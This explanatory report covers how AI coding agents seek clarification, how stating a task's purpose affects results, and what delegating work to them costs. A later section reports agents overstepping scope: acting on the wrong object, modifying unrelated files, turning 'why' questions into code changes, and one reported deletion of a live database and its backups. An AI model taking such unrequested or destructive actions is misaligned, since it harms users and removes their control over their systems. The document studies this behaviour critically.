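In a planning mode, the agent and user discuss the work before it starts. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes Anthropic's coding agent as most like a simple chatbot in its plan mode. With automatic approval on, the agent can take many steps without the user's permission, though it still asks for clarification as needed. A user who reviews a plan can notice a wrong assumption about the task's purpose before the agent acts on it, but only if the plan mentions the purpose. A list of files to change and tests to run could be the same for two different purposes until the work is well under way. When Liu and colleagues made agents plan first in TiGanEval, none of them completed more tasks.

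### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic studied real work rather than benchmark tasks. It analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the rate could still be low even on complex tasks.

Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for these stops and interruptions, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn lasts from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

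| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
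| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague or incomplete requests account for only 13% of the stops. Some of the choices between approaches may also have concerned purpose, since the better approach often depends on what the software is for, but an agent can offer two technical options without considering that. Users most often interrupted to add context or corrections, in nearly a third of cases, and a question could presumably have brought out some of that information earlier.

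Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. The reliance on Claude's own classifications is another weakness. The sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026, and almost all concern software. A user was present in every session, so they are a poor guide to unattended work.

The length of a turn also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a silent assumption does little harm if the user can correct it that soon. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, but experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.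 Watching works less well when the user never stated the purpose, because every step may look right even if the agent has assumed the wrong purpose.

### When users would rather not answer

Many people just want the work done. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a mother of three describes building a website to organise her family. She didn't want "a dozen follow-up questions," and her prompt told the model to ask none and make reasonable design decisions itself. This is a fair demand, because someone who delegates a task to save time gains little if she has to answer a long list of questions first.

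Models told to ask also tend to ask too much. In Herlihy and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 to ask about important missing factors often led it to ask more than three questions when requests were vaguest. On Ambig-DS, Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked too many questions about style. If an agent asks about the purpose only after six questions about details such as the font and the file format, it has used up most of the user's patience on things it could have decided itself.

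The evidence about users' patience is less one-sided. Herlihy and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged with clarifying questions from search engines and from conversational systems that predate current chatbots. But those users weren't delegating a report. The film experiment can't show how patient users are, because its simulated users never lost patience and left. Counts of needless questions, such as LHAW's, don't measure users' annoyance, since a judge model decides which questions are needless.

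A small comparison supports asking at least one question when a request is vague. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT, Claude a Gemini dostaly stejné neurčité úkoly* describes a test in which Mahnoor Faisal, a journalist at the technology magazine XDA, gave three chatbots the same five vague tasks with their memory features off. When she asked for a business website, ChatGPT immediately built a working one based on its own assumptions. Claude first asked about the business and the features it needed, then built pages for a fictional café. Faisal thought Claude's result fitted the task better. On another task, ChatGPT let her choose from ready-made options to narrow down her needs, which takes less effort than typing a reply. This is only one journalist's trial, but when someone requests a business website without describing the business, a question is clearly worth the few seconds it takes.

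The mother, by contrast, said in her prompt that the site was for a busy household with three children, listed what the calendar, meal planner and chore tracker had to do, and asked the model to report anything it couldn't verify. She could reasonably forbid questions because she had already answered the most important one, which was what the site was for.

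## Methods that make models establish the goal first

If a developer simply tells a coding agent to ask about anything unclear, one model has to look for gaps in the request while it does the work, and it often misses them. Some researchers have therefore made looking for gaps a separate job, and others have trained models to ask more useful questions. (TPNLL, the training loss that ties an agent's actions to the text of its task, is meant for goals that the request does state.)

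### A second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested a pair of agents on real software problems whose descriptions lacked crucial details. The main agent explored and edited the code, while the intent agent followed the record of that work and called for a question when the user needed to supply information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

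*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised version of the study, gives results for a second model and for agents that did not need to ask or could not ask.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Incomplete description, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Incomplete description, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
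| Complete description | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the single agent recovered about 41% of the performance lost to missing details, and the pair recovered about 94%. The pair asked no questions on 31% of the problems and solved 77% of those, almost the same share as an agent that couldn't ask (78%). On the other problems, it asked about three questions each and solved 66%, while the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44%. Kimi K2.6 asked almost nine questions each on 87% of the problems and reached the same overall rate, so many of its questions were probably unnecessary.

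The pair also asked earlier, when an answer is more likely to save work. It asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages, while the single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of checker with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a much smaller benefit. The test used 419 incomplete programming tasks, each with a list of the questions that needed asking, and 80 complete tasks. The agents could ask up to five questions per task. The table gives averages across the four models.

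| Method | Share of the needed questions that the agent asked | Share of the agent's questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides whether to ask | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| A second agent checks for gaps | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The checker found a few more of the needed questions but also asked more unnecessary ones. It may have helped so little because these agents wrote a program directly from a description, which left the checker little work to observe. Fang and colleagues also used a different measure from Edwards and Schuster, counting good questions rather than solved problems.

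### Testing whether an answer would change the result

CONTRA, the method that did best in that comparison, keeps a question only if different answers would lead to programs that behave differently. Suppose someone wants a program that ranks players by score but doesn't say how to handle ties. The model first lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers. For ties, the answers might be that players share a rank or appear in alphabetical order. It then discards questions that are irrelevant to what the program must do or that the request already answers.

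For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. The question is kept if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input. Requiring agreement stops a bug in a single program from making a question look important. The model then asks these questions one at a time, dropping any that the user's earlier answers have settled.

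Comparing programs removes some good questions along with the bad ones. When Fang and colleagues skipped this step with GPT-5-mini, the model asked 38.9% of the needed questions, up from 34.6%, but 28.0% of the questions it asked were needed, down from 36.2%. The step also requires six programs to test each question.

A model can't run a contract summary the way it can run code, but it could outline one version for a board and another for a new employee, then compare them. The outlines would clearly differ, which would show that the model should ask who will read the summary. But it can make this comparison only if it first identifies both possible readers.

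Another check takes much less work because it needs only a prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent scores the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A score of 0 means the goal settles everything, and 0.5 means it leaves open at least one choice where the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. That is a good test for the contract summary, which has many valid versions that wouldn't satisfy the manager.

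### Training on questions that matter and that users can answer

CLARITI, the small model that matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking fewer questions, was trained with rewards based on two studies of what makes a question useful. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which kinds of missing information most reduce an agent's success. They removed different kinds of information from software problem reports and ran an agent on 700 of the incomplete reports. The agent solved 43.8% of the problems with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

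They then divided the credit for success among six kinds of information using *Shapley values*. A Shapley value measures how much a factor adds to a predicted result, averaged over different combinations of the other factors. The researchers turned these values into weights for training:

| Kind of information | Weight |
|---|---|
| What is going wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 |
| How to implement the solution | 0.184 |
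| Software versions and settings | 0.163 |
| How to reproduce the problem | 0.143 |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 |
| Outside references | 0.065 |

"What should happen instead" is the closest of these to a goal, but it ranks fifth, so a model that always asks about the goal first may waste a question. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. It also may not apply outside software repair, since a crash report already implies that the program should stop crashing, while a request for a test plan implies much less about what the plan is for.

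For the second study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano wrote questions about 500 incomplete reports. A judge model counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't. The answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as copying an error message, giving the exact Python version or running a command. Users could rarely answer questions about the software's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run.

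Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned both findings into a reward for each set of questions. The reward combines four scores:

- *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
- *Diversity* is the share that don't closely resemble the model's other questions, including its questions about other reports.
- *Answerability* is the share that the full report answers.
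- *Relevance* reflects the weights in the table.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails any check earns nothing and skips the remaining checks. For example, a set fails if more than half of its questions are redundant. Without that check, the model could earn a high answerability score by asking for an error code that the report already gives.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, first on example questions and then with the reward. They tested the results on 250 problems, with the same coding agent doing the repairs each time.

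| What the agent received | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report only | 22.4% | – |
| Answers to questions from a model trained only on examples | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| The same, after training with a reward that omits answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| The same, after training with a reward that omits relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| The same, after training with the full reward (CLARITI) | 36.8% | 3.0 |
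| Full report | 41.6% | – |

Learning from examples alone barely helped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that questions users can't answer do harm by filling the agent's input with useless text. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table, because leaving answerability out of the reward lowered the answerability score only from 0.373 to 0.341. Even with the full reward, most of the questions asked for information the full report didn't contain. CLARITI differed more clearly from GPT-5 in what it asked about, with 26.4% of its questions concerning what was going wrong, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

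*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* addresses the goal more directly, by training agents with a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about what the user wants to achieve. The agents make bookings or change orders.

### Training with a limited number of questions

M R and colleagues, whose family breakfast example introduced the four possible responses, trained a model to learn as much as it could from a few questions. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid 1 to 15 of them from each description, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, another 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only this request. It asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail, then wrote a full description for an image generator. The simulated user knew the original description but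 answered only what the assistant asked.

The reward for an attempt is

r = hidden details in the final description / number of hidden details.

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and the training compared every attempt with their average:

A = r − average r of the 32 attempts.

If the attempts recovered 40% of the details on average and one recovered 60%, that attempt's advantage is A = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training makes its questions more likely. Most attempts will include any detail that the assistant can guess from the request, so guessing it adds little to an attempt's advantage. The advantage comes mainly from asking a question that the other attempts missed.

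The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it asked one question for each, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so the training improved the model's questions and not its guesses.

M R and colleagues also tested simulated users who might stop answering at any point. The trained model still recovered 69.1% of the details. A version trained with such users did no better, recovering 65.9%.

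The models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. This is unsurprising, since the number of questions was fixed during training and neither version had practised stopping.

The improvement carried over to people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered questions for as long as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant's pictures were closer to the photographs. Participants answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total.

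This training would probably not teach a model to ask what a picture is for. The hidden details described what the photographs showed, and the simulated user avoided answers that the description didn't support. Asking "Is this for a furniture catalogue?" would therefore have used up a question without recovering any details, even though it is the most useful question in the example that opens the paper. The participants had no purpose for the pictures either, since their task was to match a photograph. Developers could correct this by including the purpose in the complete description and giving higher rewards for details that serve it.

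### Helping people who have not decided what they want

Asking users about their purpose fails if they haven't decided on one. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models for users who are still working out what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. For a poem, one branch might go from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". At first the user knows only that the poem should include an animal, and can't ask for a cat or answer "What type of pet?" until the conversation has brought up that possibility.

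A wish becomes clear when the model asks about that specific possibility or shows a draft that contains it. Near misses help too. A user who sees several unsuitable animals gradually gets a better idea of the right one. The reward for each reply is

R = wishes that became clear − penalty for length,

where the penalty applies only above a set length and never exceeds 1. A reply that helps the user discover even one wish therefore never loses points overall, however long it is.

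Kim and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters on creative writing, technical writing and drawing, and tested them in five-turn conversations. In creative writing, the best of the trained Qwen models scored 45.2 for helping users discover what they wanted, compared with 39.0 for the original model instructed to do the same. Its replies were also about a third shorter. The gains were uneven, and in technical writing the trained Llama model did no better than the original.

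Instructions alone to help users work out what they wanted had different effects on the two models. Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its scores fell in all three kinds of task. Qwen offered concrete options, and its scores rose or stayed the same. This result partly follows from the design, because the researchers built simulated users who can't answer open questions. It doesn't show that open questions fail with real users, many of whom know what they want.

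The study with real people gives only weak support. Each of 75 participants wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Among those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen model and 72% for Qwen with instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person out of 25. Some participants felt that the trained model had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised.

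The method suits the director who wants a warehouse dashboard but hasn't decided whether it is for shift leaders or investors. If asked what the dashboard is for, the director may give only a vague reply. Two rough sketches, one with a large list of late orders and one with polished charts, would show the director what the choice means. However, the director may pick one of them just because it was offered, when the company needs something else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction at all, whom their simulated users don't fully represent.

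Models can also try to infer motives from a person's earlier activity. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) found that people rated an agent that did this as better at addressing their underlying needs, and that it was just as useful for the immediate task. Because one researcher preferred to use AI as a thinking partner, the agent suggested writing questions to test his understanding of his literature review.

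### What to put in the request

A person who knows the purpose can simply state it. A brief for the checkout test plan might read:

> Write a test plan for our checkout service. On Thursday at noon, the head of the online shop will use the results to decide whether to release the new version, which changes how we take card payments. She isn't a programmer. Two testers have two days to run the plan. It must fit in that time and show her what we left untested. You can read the code and the payment logs, but don't place orders on the live site. If you find anything that contradicts this, ask me before you write the plan.

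Given the decision, the model should put card payments first and leave out tests that couldn't affect the release. The reader needs to know what a failed test would mean for customers, not which function failed. The deadline limits the plan to about 32 hours of testing. The model can check its draft against the sentence about what would make the plan useless, which would rule out a three-week schedule. For the double charges, that sentence might be "It's no use to us if every test can pass while the service still charges people twice."

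The sentence about the logs and the live site follows advice from Huang and colleagues. They recommend stating which data the agent may use, which actions it may take and which changes need approval, because agents seldom ask about such limits. They also recommend stating the required result and identifying the relevant files. They based this advice on their results with incomplete tasks but did not test it.

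Naming the reader also has some indirect support. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, suggests that they sometimes fail because they don't know what readers are trying to accomplish. Agents can't always work this out without being told.

The experiments closest to testing such a brief add less to the request. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) measured how often a model's replies respected what a person wanted from a conversation. The replies did so 65% of the time without added guidance and 93% of the time when the prompt stated the intent. When the prompt only told the model to "consider what this person is looking for", the rate fell to 45%, apparently because the model treated this as permission to offer help. The test had only 60 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two prompts is large. This suggests that a user should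 write "this is for Thursday's release decision" rather than "think about what I need this for".

*Pixels or Code?* (2026) compared short instructions with explicit ones for 316 changes to visual documents. One short instruction was to lower the minimum order on a sales dashboard from $50 to $40. The explicit version added that two orders were no longer at risk and that the revenue at risk should fall from $126.50 to $38.50. With explicit instructions, the score for making these follow-on changes rose from 0.55 to 0.87. The score for visual quality stayed at 4.45, so documents that missed the follow-on changes looked as good as correct ones.

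The explicit instructions contained much of the answer, so that gain is weak evidence of how much stating a purpose would help. Someone who wrote "we use this dashboard to decide which orders to chase" would leave the model to work out the consequences. Extra information also doesn't always help much. When Wen and colleagues removed only preferences, such as the intended audience, from research questions, the reports usually scored almost as well. A stated purpose probably matters most when it determines what to include, as it does for the test plan.

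People who often delegate to coding agents can put standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agents read before they start. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* suggests telling the agent to ask before coding if a task has no success criteria, and to present different interpretations as numbered options. These instructions are more specific than "ask if anything is unclear", but the post doesn't test them. They also wouldn't lead the agent to ask what a task is for if the request already has success criteria.

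### When requirements arrive one at a time

Even an agent that learns everything the user wants may not deliver it. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 software tasks with complete instructions into conversations. The simulated user is based on a common type in real coding sessions, the senior developer who writes short messages and criticises details. This user starts with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each version and adds requirements until all have been given. The final software must pass the original task's checks.

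| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks in conversation, although they took three to four times as many steps. Not knowing the goal explains only a small part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues divided each task into smaller goals and had a model check which ones the agent's work addressed. After the vague opening request, some of the models' plans covered more than 80% of these goals. By the end, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of them on average, yet they solved only 19 to 27% of the tasks.

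A judge model assigned causes to 287 failed runs, sometimes several to one run. Technical bugs made up about a third of the causes, and requirements that the agent had been given but never carried out made up about another third. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions accounted for about 14%. Another 12% were necessary requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is partly a fault of the test. Better questions could have prevented some of the failures in the last two groups, but they wouldn't have fixed the bugs or made the agent carry out requirements it already had.

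The slow release of requirements also explains less of the drop than it appears to in the main comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a simpler user who gave the requirements when the agent asked. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the demanding one when the same model played both. Most of the fall from 50.7% therefore remained even with a cooperative user. These are single runs of 75 tasks, so the results for the two users differ by only five tasks. Which model played the user mattered about as much, since Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% when GPT-5.5 played the demanding one.

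Planning is not enough either. The agents in SWE-Interact had instructions to save a plan before coding, but even the two strongest models failed about three-quarters of the tasks. The agents often forgot requirements, which suggests a more modest precaution: keeping one written list of everything the user has asked for and checking the finished work against it. For example, a user who first mentions the Thursday deadline in a fifth message can check that the final test plan still fits into two days.

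## What follows from delegating such work

Most experiments so far end when the model delivers its result. At work, the result usually goes on to someone else. The board members who read the manager's contract summary don't know what the manager typed, and the testers who carry out a checkout plan may never have met the person who asked for it.

### Polished work that doesn't help

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, named one form of this problem *workslop*. The term means AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025).

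BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, report that 41% recalled receiving a specific piece of workslop that affected their work. Fifty-three percent admitted that at least part of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, and one in ten said this of at least half of it.

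A missing purpose explains some of this. The article that introduced the term, as quoted in Willison (2025), describes some of the work as "missing crucial context about the project at hand." But the survey figures don't separate this fault from others. A board member might call a contract summary workslop because it was written for a new employee, or because it gets the price wrong. The figures also leave out work that didn't suit its purpose when nobody noticed. Wen and colleagues' research reports could easily be in that group, since their citations were sound even when the reports answered a different question.

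BetterUp has an interest in the result. Two of the three people who wrote the 2026 article work there, one as chief executive, and the company's summary of the findings presents its product as a remedy. The respondents also relied on memory, and they may not always have known whether a colleague had used AI.

The estimated cost needs even more care. According to AB magazine, recipients spent nearly two hours on each piece of workslop, which the researchers valued at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of staff who receive workslop in a given month. But recipients thought they would have saved only about 20 minutes if the sender hadn't used AI. On that estimate, AI caused about a sixth of the cost, or $1.5 million of the $9 million, and the company would have lost the rest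 to bad memos and slides anyway.

This is a good reply to the complaint about workslop, but it has two weaknesses. The recipients had to imagine what a colleague would have written without AI, so the 20-minute figure is a guess. The comparison is also per document. If a model lets someone send ten reports instead of two, the recipient may spend only slightly longer on each and still lose most of a day.

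Niederhoffer and colleagues blame management. In their survey, 41% of employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving them detailed instructions. One company president described the message from above as "use it everywhere every day." That instruction names a tool without saying what it is for, which is the same fault as in the requests studied in this field.

People who felt competent and in control when using AI were half as likely to produce workslop. The Conversation's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that training is associated with fewer errors. These findings don't show that confidence or training improves people's work, since careful workers may be more likely to have both.

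### How much agent code people keep

Software projects keep records of what happens to delegated work, whereas recipients of a bad memo can only estimate how it affected them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects, whose developers had agreed to log their work. In the sessions where the researchers could trace the code, 59.4% of what the agents wrote ended up in a version the developer saved to the project. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agent or the developer overwrote the rest.

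Users also corrected the agents often. In sessions with Claude Code, they interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, but Anthropic's own study of Claude Code found the opposite. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how seldom the agent asked and don't explain the difference between the studies. Their sessions come only from people who chose to publish them, which may explain part of the difference.

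It is unclear how much of this rework agents would have prevented by asking what the task was for. The most common kind of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and keeps correcting details. Some corrections had nothing to do with missing information. One user asked the agent to update a project's introductory file, and it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

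Showing users a plan seems to help them step in early. In 14.7% of the cases where users interrupted an agent, it had just finished a plan, although finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. A finished plan is a natural place to interrupt because the agent has not yet changed any code. Still, these users evidently saw something in the plan that they wanted to change.

Discarded code is arguably no great loss. The median session cost $0.92 to $2.71 per 100 saved lines and took 5.5 to 10.7 minutes, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. A discarded version can also be useful if it reveals a missing requirement, as Weber's grading application did. A judge model scored 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The share of code that developers kept rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59.4% in September, though the later release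 covers many more projects and a different mix of agents.

These figures overstate the agents' performance in some ways. The times leave out work before and after the session, such as reviewing the code. A user who abandons a session entirely may never publish it, so the worst sessions are probably missing. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned this way and scored zero, the average success score would be 51.2 instead of 73.2.

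Keeping code doesn't prove that it suits its purpose either. Where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, developers kept a larger share of its work, 65.0%. But that code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Developers may have kept more because the code suited its purpose better, or because they checked it less closely.

### Changes nobody asked for

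A developer can delete unwanted code but may be unable to undo what an agent has done to a running system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code or returning a service to its previous version. It used 32 versions of the instruction for each operation, 2,208 in all, which varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how exactly they identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. One version of each instruction was fully explicit.

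According to the paper's abstract, 55.8 to 67.8% of runs broke at least one boundary, either by changing the wrong object or by doing more than the job required. This range covers five combinations of model and harness and counts only runs in which the agent acted. Agents often stopped without acting, so the share of all runs that broke a boundary was lower, at 27.0 to 46.3%.

The table shows how often agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more.

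| What varied in the instruction | Clearest wording, or least possible damage | Vaguest wording, or most possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to change | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| What action the user intended | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How much damage a mistake could do | 42.4% | 43.0% |

Naming the object mattered much more than making the intention clear. If an instruction says to delete "the old one" and three branches are old, an agent that understands perfectly why the user is tidying up may still delete the wrong branch. A stated purpose could sometimes narrow the choice, though the experiment didn't test this. For example, an agent that knows the branch has to go because its changes are already in the released product can check which branch's changes were released.

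The agents were no more careful when a mistake could do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the possible damage was small and in 64.0% where it was large.

Agents asked more often as the object became harder to identify. But when the intended action went from fairly vague to very vague, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 49.6% of runs, down from 63.1%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague intention gives it nothing specific to ask about. If they are right, a missing purpose will rarely prompt a question, because it doesn't give the agent a set of options to choose from.

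These results come from small models that ran without asking anyone for confirmation. Even when the instruction named the object exactly, the agent went further than it should have in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted, so unclear wording isn't the whole explanation.

Telling an agent what it may do can prevent some of this. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Some prompts stated what the user had consented to. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing that statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 3.9% to 15.8% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In a larger set where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The statement therefore helps a great deal in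 some situations, but perhaps only slightly on average.

The harness made a bigger difference. Qu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. They found out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of the Claude Code runs and 1.1% of the OpenHands runs. The extra caution doesn't seem to have kept the model from finishing tasks, since it completed 74.8% of them in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code. The comparison favours OpenHands somewhat, because its figures leave out runs that exceeded the time limit.

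Unrequested changes can be hard to spot in work that otherwise succeeds. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents that appeared to complete file-management tasks also modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs.

Evidence from more realistic sessions is less alarming. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and had another model continue them with situations that might lead an agent to overreach. It tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are newer than most of the models in the other two studies. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means almost no overreach, the three models' average scores ranged from 1.38 to 1.53, and about seven in ten cases scored 1.

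A low average is reassuring about typical work but less so about rare disasters, one of which can outweigh thousands of uneventful sessions. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

The user's purpose also matters directly in one of Lim and Neo's situations, where the user asked only how or why something worked, such as "why is this slow?" Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. A user who asks why a program is slow may want to decide whether it is worth fixing, and an agent that starts changing the code assumes the user has already decided.

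### What people stop working out for themselves

Bolton's argument that testers learn by planning applies to other delegated work. A manager who summarises a contract for the board has to decide which clauses affect the renewal, and will probably remember them at the meeting. If the manager delegates the summary, he or she doesn't have to make that decision.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some evidence of how closely people examine what they receive. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artefact, such as code or a document. The table compares those conversations with the rest.

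| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artefact, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

People who wanted an artefact explained more about what they wanted, then examined the result less. The lower scrutiny is surprising because conversations with artefacts involved more refinement. Across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't.

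Anthropic lists several possible reasons why people asked less when they received an artefact. Users may assume that polished work is finished, or they may check it outside the conversation by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Some artefacts, such as a page layout, contain few facts to check. A model classified the conversations, and the comparison can't show that the artefact caused the difference.

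The index also didn't measure what users understood afterwards. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that people who hand more of a task to an automated system can lose track of the situation and be less able to step in when they have to. It also cites research in which making people think for themselves first reduced their uncritical reliance on AI, although they liked the tool less. A clarifying question may have a similar, smaller effect.

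The best reply is that understanding takes time, and people don't need to understand everything they delegate, such as the audit plan. Delegating may also teach people a different skill, describing what they need. Anthropic (2026) reports in its March Economic Index that more experienced users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. But this may instead be because people who never got good results stopped using it.

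The index's figures partly support this reply, since users clarified their goals most when they wanted an artefact. In that sense, delegation led them to do some of the thinking. But a user who states a clear goal may still not have thought about what the task is for.

### What people gain by delegating

Despite these costs, most people who use AI at work believe it saves them time. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that 92% of more than 1,100 US users surveyed by Zapier, which sells automation software, said AI made them more productive, even though the average user spent about four and a half hours a week correcting or redoing its output.

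Workday, another software company, studied 3,200 leaders and employees. According to a summary by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, the study found that people lose about 37% of the time AI saves them to correcting its work. Someone who saves ten hours would therefore keep more than six. Yet only 14% of employees consistently came out ahead, so many people probably gain little despite that average.

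Both companies sell products that use AI, and people are not always good judges of their own productivity. The surveys also measure only the time of the person using the tool. If the manager saves an hour on the contract summary but five board members each spend an extra 15 minutes working out what it means for the renewal, the company loses time overall, even though the manager reports a gain.

For many tasks, the risk of misunderstanding the purpose is small. In SWE-chat, 12.6% of prompts concerned routine version-control work, such as saving and sharing changes, and another 12.1% asked for help finding and fixing faults. An agent rarely needs to ask why someone wants a change saved or a crash repaired. The risk is also small for documents that follow a settled practice, such as Mozilla's test plans. The four problems above matter most for one-off work that other people will use, because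 the model has no settled practice to follow and those people may not be able to correct its guess.

### Who is answerable for a purpose nobody stated

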